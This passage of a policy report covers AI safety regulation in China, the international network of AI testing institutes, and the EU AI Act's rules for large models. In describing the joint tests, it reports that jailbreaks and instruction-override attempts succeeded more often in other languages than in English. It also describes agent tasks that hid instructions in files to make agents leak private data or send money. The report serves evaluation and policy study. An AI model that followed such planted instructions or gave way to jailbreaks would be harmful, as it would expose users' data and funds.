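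The 2024 document did mention severe dangers, telling companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. The 2025 standard does add a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which also worry the American office. But assessors check only that the company has a method and keeps records, so the two governments do not yet have a common test for backdoors.

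China has instead addressed severe risks in documents with less legal force. In September 2025 TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which refines the risk categories of the 2024 edition and adds principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considers the framework perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives models knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The framework warns that extremists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. It also discusses loss of human control. But the framework is guidance, and a company can release a model without passing any test based on it.

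The committee's emergency guide from the same month sorts incidents into four grades of severity. According to Mondaq, grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks fall into at least the second-lowest grade, and the provider must tell the authorities immediately if such incidents occur five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might have a harmful social effect.

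The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that sets out what the state should support and strengthen. It specifies no test or threshold. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the article as requiring ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, which overstates what it requires of companies. The article's main effect may be to give later regulations a firmer legal basis.

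Two newer sets of rules deal with particular products. The measures on human-like services cover chatbots that simulate a person, and the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) lists them as the latest addition to the system. One of the services added to the register in September and October 2026 was of this kind. The other set concerns agents, which act on a user's behalf. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that the CAC and two economic ministries have issued opinions directing regulators to use filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. A mandatory safety standard for agents was still a draft at that point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concluded in October that Chinese law does not cover agents at all. This is too strong if the opinions count as law, but fair as a description of the duties a company could break today.

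In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments that no regulator enforces. The commitments cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses.

### Two readings of the regime

One reading is that China already has a working system for controlling models before release, which the United States lacks. Chinese officials get access to a model before the public does and can keep it offline until the developer changes it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the government could build on the required assessments, monitoring and incident response to address more severe threats. In principle this would be easy, because TC260 could add a group of questions on biological weapons to the list of risks, and every provider that follows the standard would have to test for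 them.

The system can also be read as censorship with little bearing on catastrophic risk. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party considers objectionable. CSET also questions how far companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models. Pi and colleagues are unsure whether the authorities can verify the detailed documents they receive.

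The first reading correctly describes the state's powers, and the second describes how the state uses them now. Extending the system would also be harder than adding questions. A refusal test needs a list of questions and someone to read the answers. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen needs specialists, secure facilities and far more time per model. An office that handles hundreds of filings a year would have to select a few models for such tests. The Interim Measures give it no way to do so, because the duty to file depends on whether the public can use a service, not on the model's capability or training compute. A developer could therefore use a very dangerous model internally for months without filing.

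### Who could speak for China

A foreign institute that wanted to compare tests with China would have several possible partners.

| Body | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | See models before release, demand explanations of data and algorithms, keep services offline | A published method for testing severe risks |
| TC260 | Write test methods that companies follow | Power to inspect or punish |
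| CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry | Evaluate models and advise government | Power over release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Evaluate models and do safety research | Power to demand access or documents |
| CnAISDA | Represent China in talks with foreign institutes | Regulatory power and a testing programme of its own |

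CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for Carnegie from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The paper describes a coalition of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, that mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. CnAISDA's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest find this credible, but the exact relationship with the government is unclear.

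The coalition form spared Beijing from choosing one institution over its rivals and let it join international discussions without placing new duties on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think official backing came mainly from a wish to take part in global governance, although several of the experts involved seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. Their account dates from June 2025, a month before China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could take over some of the coalition's diplomatic work.

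CnAISDA's members are more useful for joint testing than the association itself. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI have all evaluated models, testing for risks that range from content that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. Foreign testers could check it by running the same tasks on the same open-weight model. A good result would still not bind the CAC, just as the 1998 medicines annex could not make the FDA trust European inspectors.

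TC260 would be the natural partner for developing shared testing methods. Companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft its 2025 standard, so an agreed test could spread quickly among Chinese developers. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped draft the standard, which is likely to concern foreign governments. CSET also finds that the committee has become less transparent. The 2025 standard appeared on its website more than two months after it was issued.

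The CAC has the real power, and an agreement that did not involve it could cover research but not recognition. Its stated aims allow for international contact. The statement that accompanied Framework 2.0, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, refers to cooperation across borders and under multilateral mechanisms. But Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires everyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection to protect state and commercial secrets, and forbids them to leak or unlawfully pass on what they learn. The word "unlawfully" would probably allow an exchange that the government had authorised, but a provincial official or a contracted tester could not send results to a colleague in Brussels without that authorisation.

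### Chinese data and foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 sets a stricter limit for companies. Organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so training logs, internal test results and incident reports seem to count. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

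Whether this covers a reply to an information request from the European Commission depends largely on what counts as a law-enforcement body, which the law does not define. In ordinary Chinese administrative usage, the term includes agencies that enforce regulations as well as the police, and the AI Office supervises a binding law under which the Commission can impose fines. However, Article 36 opens with treaties and reciprocity, which suggests that it was meant for formal legal assistance between states, and exporters routinely send foreign regulators documents about their products. The wider interpretation seems more likely to prevail if Beijing wants it to, and a cautious company would ask for approval before replying. The government could then delay or refuse, leaving the company to choose between breaking Chinese law and risking a European fine.

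A company could avoid the problem by replying with reports and model weights that are already public, or with data it stores in Europe, which Article 36 does not mention. Moving records there just before answering would be risky, since the authorities might see it as evasion. The American standards body has no enforcement role, so Article 36 may not apply to a Chinese developer that voluntarily gives it documents, although China's other controls on exporting important data still could.

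Article 36 does much less to prevent foreign testing, because an evaluator can download an open-weight model, or query a model through an API, without needing any records from the developer. Testing a service hosted in China for weaknesses carries more legal risk, because the amended Cybersecurity Law covers foreign organisations whose activities endanger the country's network security.

In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on certain AI technologies, including large language models and agents. Access through a programming interface or web application would remain unrestricted even if the underlying model was restricted, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the procedures for releasing models openly and authorising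 their use overseas. If the draft takes effect as proposed, foreign testers could keep black-box access to a restricted Chinese model, but white-box access might require an export licence.

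## The international network of AI institutes and its joint tests, 2023 to 2026

China is not a member of the main forum where governments test AI models together, although it attended the summit from which that forum grew. At that summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China joined the United States, the EU and others in signing a declaration that supported an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also backed a statement on working with developers to test new models.

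In April 2024 the American institute, then called AISI, agreed under a memorandum of understanding with the UK AI Safety Institute to align their testing methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. A few days later, at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, it agreed with the EU's AI Office to start a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. The British arrangement was more ambitious because it included joint testing, but neither arrangement required the partners to accept each other's findings.

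The British and American institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Dividing the work covers more risks, but it cannot show whether two institutes would get the same answer to the same question.

### Who belongs to the network

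The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) traces it to a statement of intent issued in Seoul that May. Membership was still unsettled in September, when *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* listed Germany and Italy as members and left out Kenya. The same paper interpreted a document from a Communist Party plenum as committing China to found its own institute. This was a generous reading, because the document called for a system of safety supervision, which need not involve an institute.

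CnAISDA, launched three months after the network, is not a member, and American policy makes its admission unlikely. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes practices that "counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation. The network does test models in Chinese. In one exercise, Australia checked the Mandarin answers and Canada checked the Cantonese ones.

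The members have published three joint exercises.

| Published | Models | Subjects | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | United States, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025, full report in June | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking | Singapore and the UK, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia |
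| July 2025 | Not named | Agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking | Singapore, UK, EU AI Office and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

### One model, three scores

The first exercise offers the clearest comparison because three institutes independently gave the same model the same questions. The mathematics test, GSM8K, consists of word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Their first results still differed by more than five percentage points.

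The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. A model that reaches the length limit before giving its final answer gets no credit, even if its arithmetic is right. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. More than 60% of the answers Singapore had first counted as wrong were therefore measurement errors.

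The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether a model invents a response. The institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute asked the model to reason first and spent time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore, where the prompt included four examples, and 73.3 in the UK, where it included none. Each institute had correctly measured something slightly different, so this time there was no bug to fix. The model would have met a regulatory threshold of 80 only in the American test.

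The United States alone ran the third test, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The Americans had supplied examples of reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Languages, laws and judges

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore and Japan led this part, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others were jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its instructions. Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in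 other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

When reviewers reached different verdicts on a model's answers to the English and translated versions of a prompt, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the reviewers judged similar answers differently. For example, one prompt asked how a rogue agent in a "digital war" had disabled copyright protection. The English reviewer thought the model's answer was too vague to act on, while the French reviewer thought a similar answer was detailed enough to be harmful. Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and one reached a different verdict on a second reading.

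Differences between national laws also caused problems. One prompt was based on the assumption that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was protected by copyright, but the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so a helpful answer there broke no law. Governments that recognised each other's safeguard tests would have to agree on whose law defined the harm.

The largest discrepancies came from using an AI model as the judge. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people found 81 unacceptable answers from one of the models, and the AI judge missed 40 of them. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, compared with about 80% if it had used people.

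Japan also ran the Japanese tests on its own systems. Attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. In Singapore's run, such attempts succeeded about half the time in Japanese against at least one of the models. Software apparently graded Japan's run, while people graded Singapore's, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the two runs came from the computers and settings.

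The other part of the exercise concerned hacking. The UK ran Mistral Large on two sets of tasks, one of which France had developed privately, and the United States and the European Commission helped analyse the results. The members agreed on all the prompts for this part beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in November, when they had to reconcile their methods afterwards.

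### Testing agents

In July 2025 the network turned to testing agents, AI systems that use tools and act in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them. The American office was still part of the network, however. It attended the directors' meeting that July, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the testers used its version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

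To test for fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. These figures reflect ability as well as safety, because on some innocent tasks an agent also failed if it could not get its tools to work. The two AI judges were less reliable than in the previous exercise, and disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

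The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia handled the hacking tasks. They gave two open models 40 difficult tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings to learn which ones matter. This exercise is therefore weaker evidence than the first on whether institutes working separately would get the same score.

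Most of the changes had little effect. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference to success overall. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models often ran them another way, though they used far more tokens, the word fragments that models process. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

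The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Higher temperatures reduced the success of the model that Seah and colleagues call E, but not of the other, F. This may be because two further settings kept F from choosing very unlikely words. Two models at the same temperature are therefore not necessarily tested under the same conditions. The shorter account in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* swaps the two models, probably by mistake, since the detailed analysis consistently attributes the decline to E.

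Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. Error messages suggested such faults in 40% of F's failures on Intercode and 13% of E's. In one task, four of the ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist.

The first exercise, in 2024, found that small differences in method could have a large effect, while the third, in 2025, found that most did not. These results are compatible because the three institutes in the 2025 exercise began from an agreed baseline and changed one thing at a time, whereas the differences in 2024 included a fault that no one had noticed. The 2025 exercise also covered only two models and a few variations, so it could have missed moderate effects.

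### When a gap between two scores means something

Suppose two institutes test the same model on 50 tasks each, drawn at random from a common pool, and report success rates of 60% and 45%. (The second gave half marks for one task, which hardly affects the calculation.) Some of the gap may be luck, both in the tasks each institute drew and in how the model happened to respond. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n):

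- For the first institute, √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.069, or 6.9 points.
- For the second, √(0.45 × 0.55 / 50) = 0.070, or 7.0 points.
- For the difference between them, √(0.069² + 0.070²) = 0.099, or 9.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 19.4 points (1.96 standard errors) on either side of the result, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in the second institute's favour to 34 in the first's. That range includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance. If the two institutes' methods were equally good at drawing out the model's ability, a gap at least this large would still appear about 13% of the time.

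This matters if a regulator acts at a threshold of, say, 50%. The model scores above the threshold in one report and below it in the other, but the intervals for both scores (46% to 74% and 31% to 59%) include 50%, so neither report establishes which side of the threshold the model is on. The institutes would need at least 84 tasks each for a 15-point gap to be statistically significant, and about 170 each for an 80% probability of detecting a real gap of that size. They could also use the same 50 tasks and compare the results task by task, which usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap.

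More tasks would not remove differences in method. With 1,000 tasks each, chance would account for a gap of only about 4 points, but a prompt poorly suited to the model would lower its score as much as before.

The number of attempts could explain the whole gap. If the model always solved 15 of the 50 tasks, solved another 15 half the time and never solved the other 20, it would average 45% with one attempt per task. With ten attempts per task and only one success needed, it would almost certainly solve the first two groups and score 60%. Tasks that a model solves only some of the time seem to be common. In the hacking tests, E and F each succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the Intercode tasks.

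| Cause of a gap | Possible size | Do more tasks reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with 50 tasks each | Up to 19 points | Yes |
| Prompts | 9 points between the American and British reading scores in 2024 | No |
| Answer extraction and text limits | 6 points in Singapore's mathematics score in 2024 | No |
| Tools, if three of 50 tasks need an internet connection that one institute blocks | Up to 6 points | No |
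| Ten attempts instead of one | 15 points in the example above | No |

An authority that receives a foreign score therefore also needs the test settings and the number of tasks to tell whether its own result contradicts that score.

### What the members agree on

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published what they had agreed on 13 February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

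- decide what an evaluation is for before they begin;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use, and adjust the prompts and settings to match;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
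- consider different languages and cultures.

None of this is binding. Most of it is ordinary scientific practice, and some of it corrects problems the members had encountered in their own tests.

The members left five questions open. Three were whether every evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, and how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it. The other two, how much information evaluators should share and how closely they should follow a common report template, matter most for recognition. An official in Brussels could use an American report more easily if it followed a familiar format and included the details needed to check it, but the American office may want to withhold those details for the most dangerous abilities.

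UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes offered papers with their own answers when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. Canada's institute argued for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold datasets on weapons and hacking and details of successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision that the results will inform. Singapore's institute covered the testing of complete systems. These papers are by individual members and do not commit the others.

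The network, now often called NAAIMES, finished its first full guidance at the same time. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) turns several lessons from the joint tests into instructions. Evaluators should run each item several times, report the uncertainty, and calculate in advance how many items they need. They should also check an AI judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. The guidance defines preregistration as settling and reviewing the evaluation plan before testing starts, and describes it as good practice. The institutes had discussed this in 2024 after their mathematics scores diverged.

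### From safety to measurement

The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after the San Diego meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities and announces that the UK will coordinate the network. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The American office had already dropped "safety" from its name in June.

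The network's work has changed along with its name. When it launched in 2024, its members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to NIST's fact sheet. The 2026 guidance explains how to produce a score but leaves its interpretation to others. This makes the network less likely to produce common rules, which would require agreement on how much risk is too much.

Mutual recognition leaves each side's requirements as they are, so the change does less harm to its prospects and may even improve them. Mutual recognition most needs confidence that a test in one place would give the same result in another, and a network that concentrates on measurement can work on building that confidence. Such a network can also keep members that disagree about regulation.

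The joint exercises show that shared methods are feasible. Institutes on different continents ran the same tests, found out why their scores differed and, on the mathematics test, brought them close together. But the exercises never required an authority to rely on a partner's result. All three used mainly public benchmarks, so they hardly tested whether members would trust each other with secret questions. The results had no regulatory consequences, and the institutes told readers not to treat the second exercise's results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

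The members also played unequal parts, which limits what the exercises reveal about each one's competence. Adan and colleagues examined the members' documented roles and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from marking answers to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. In July 2025 the AI Office, by contrast, was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues use it as their example of a body that carries out tests others have designed. That experience would help it judge a foreign laboratory's work, though designing a test for a new danger takes other skills.

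In November 2026, Adan and colleagues still counted only three published exercises, the last of them more than a year old. The members plan to work next on guidance for evaluating agents. The July document mostly leaves this out, even though agents were the subject of the members' latest joint tests.

The guidance mentions European regulation once, in a footnote where NAAIMES observes that the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could follow the guidance to help meet those requirements, and the AI Office would find it awkward to call the methods unsound because it is a member of the network. The AI Office could still decide that the results did not cover what it needed to know about the model, and run its own tests.

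## The EU's rules for models above 10^25 FLOP, 2024 to 2026

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives the AI Office the power to run its own tests. The duties of GPAI providers began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to Arab48, models that reached the market before the duties began have a transitional period until August 2027.

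The Act covers any company that places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. European Commission guidance extends the duties to models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. China does not require a filing for a model without public users.

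The provider evaluates its own model, decides whether the risks are acceptable and reports to the AI Office, which can check the work. No European official has to approve the model before release, so there is usually no official European test that a foreign test could replace. A foreign result can at most become part of the evidence that the provider or the AI Office relies on.

### Which models count

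The EU first uses training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, can generate language, images or video, and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions.

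The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 sets out the procedure:

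1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate their compute before a large training run, so the notice may arrive months before the model is finished.
2. The provider may argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the category.
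3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, such as benchmark results, the size of the model and the number of users.
4. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

If a provider does not notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate it as having systemic risk after finding out. The Commission must also publish and update a list of these models.

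The compute of an ordinary language model can be estimated from two numbers. For each token of training text, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

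Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold, which Meta would have crossed after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens. The formula is approximate, but the guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. They also count fine-tuning and most of the computing used to generate artificial training data.

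In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used about 38% of that amount, so it would have fallen under the European presumption but not the American reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law from the same year uses the same figure.

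### For and against a compute threshold

A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training a model, whereas benchmark results come later and depend on how evaluators elicit the model's capabilities. Using less compute to stay below the threshold usually produces a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small companies, since a training run above 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars when the Act became law. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission presents the threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models, and expects the models in the category to change as the technology advances and society adapts.

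The main objection to the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly suggest that the presumption applied. Yet DeepSeek-V3 competed with models trained with far more compute, including Llama 3.1 405B.

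A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. If they became three times more efficient each year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute also doesn't account for gains made after training, such as those from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A company can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, giving it abilities beyond what its own training compute would suggest.

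Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission's page on *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review". No new threshold would resolve every complaint. Raising it would exempt older and less capable models whose developers used a lot of compute, while lowering it would cover efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 along with many harmless ones. The Commission can handle exceptions by designating individual models, but it has to notice each one and make a case for it.

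The Commission also needs the developer's help to check a model's training compute. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but they cannot tell from the files how many tokens it was trained on. If a Chinese developer keeps that figure secret, European officials may find it easier to test the model's abilities than to establish its compute. Exceeding the threshold is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and falling below it is even weaker evidence that a model is safe, but the threshold is a sensible way to decide which developers to question first.

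### The duties, and the exemptions for open models

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Finally, they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

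Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before it places a model on the market. The representative keeps the documentation available and answers the AI Office's questions. If a Chinese company has no European subsidiary, the Commission can deal with its representative in the EU.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

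| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
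| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

A model qualifies for the exemptions in the middle column only if its weights are downloadable, its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it freely, and its developer publishes its architecture and information on how to use it. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. The exemptions make sense for small models, because people can inspect them directly. Openness makes some duties harder to fulfil for a dangerous model, because the provider can monitor its own service but not the computers of everyone who downloaded the weights.

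### European companies that use Chinese models

European companies have been adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and run on a company's own hardware. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, Zhang Ying (2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek-V3. Zhang also writes that Chinese frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet all the systemic-risk duties, but Article 51 contains no such rule. An ordinary model of that size would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

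A company that puts Qwen into its software normally becomes the provider of an AI system, while Alibaba remains the provider of the model. Modifying the model rarely changes this. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would mean further training on about 4.9 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would use about one five-thousandth of that compute.

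The limit falls if the company can't find out or estimate the original compute. For a model without systemic risk, it becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, which a company fine-tuning a model like DeepSeek-V3 would reach after 150 billion tokens. A European company that extensively fine-tunes a Chinese model could therefore become a provider because the developer hasn't disclosed its training compute. The new provider's duties would usually cover only its modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, the company would take on the full set of duties for the modified model.

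Responsibility for a model can also shift without anyone modifying it. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model, and a European company builds it into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The company would then be breaking the licence and would have to document a model whose training records it has never seen. Tencent has excluded the EU in licences for its Hunyuan models.

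A European company that receives too little information from a provider can also complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report suspected breaches of the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

### How the Code of Practice works

Article 55 tells providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but not how. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, supplies the missing procedure in its chapter on safety and security. A company that follows it goes through roughly these steps:

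1. It writes a safety and security framework, due within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. The framework defines risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, such as how much a model helps a novice to make a known pathogen. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model can do.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. The EU's four main risks of concern, from weapons to harmful manipulation, are compulsory.
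3. It evaluates the model for each risk, and usually brings in independent external evaluators as well.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report by the time of release, with the results and the reasons for going ahead. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the company has supplied an interim one.
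6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

Each company writes its own risk tiers, so the Code does not create a common European threshold for danger. Two companies could measure the same ability, get the same result and make different decisions about release. The AI Office can challenge a tier that looks too lenient, but a foreign government trying to align its thresholds with Europe's would still find several sets.

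The Code lets a company do without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Otherwise, the company must use external evaluators with the right expertise and adequate security, and include their reports in the model report where confidentiality permits.

These criteria concern competence and independence, and nothing in the Code bars a foreign government institute. An American developer could therefore probably submit a pre-deployment test by the US standards body as external evidence. The test would help the developer only with the risks it covered, so the developer would still need evidence on, for example, harmful manipulation, which is not among the American office's main concerns. The developer would also have to run its own evaluations, and the AI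 Office could ask for details that the American testers wanted to keep secret.

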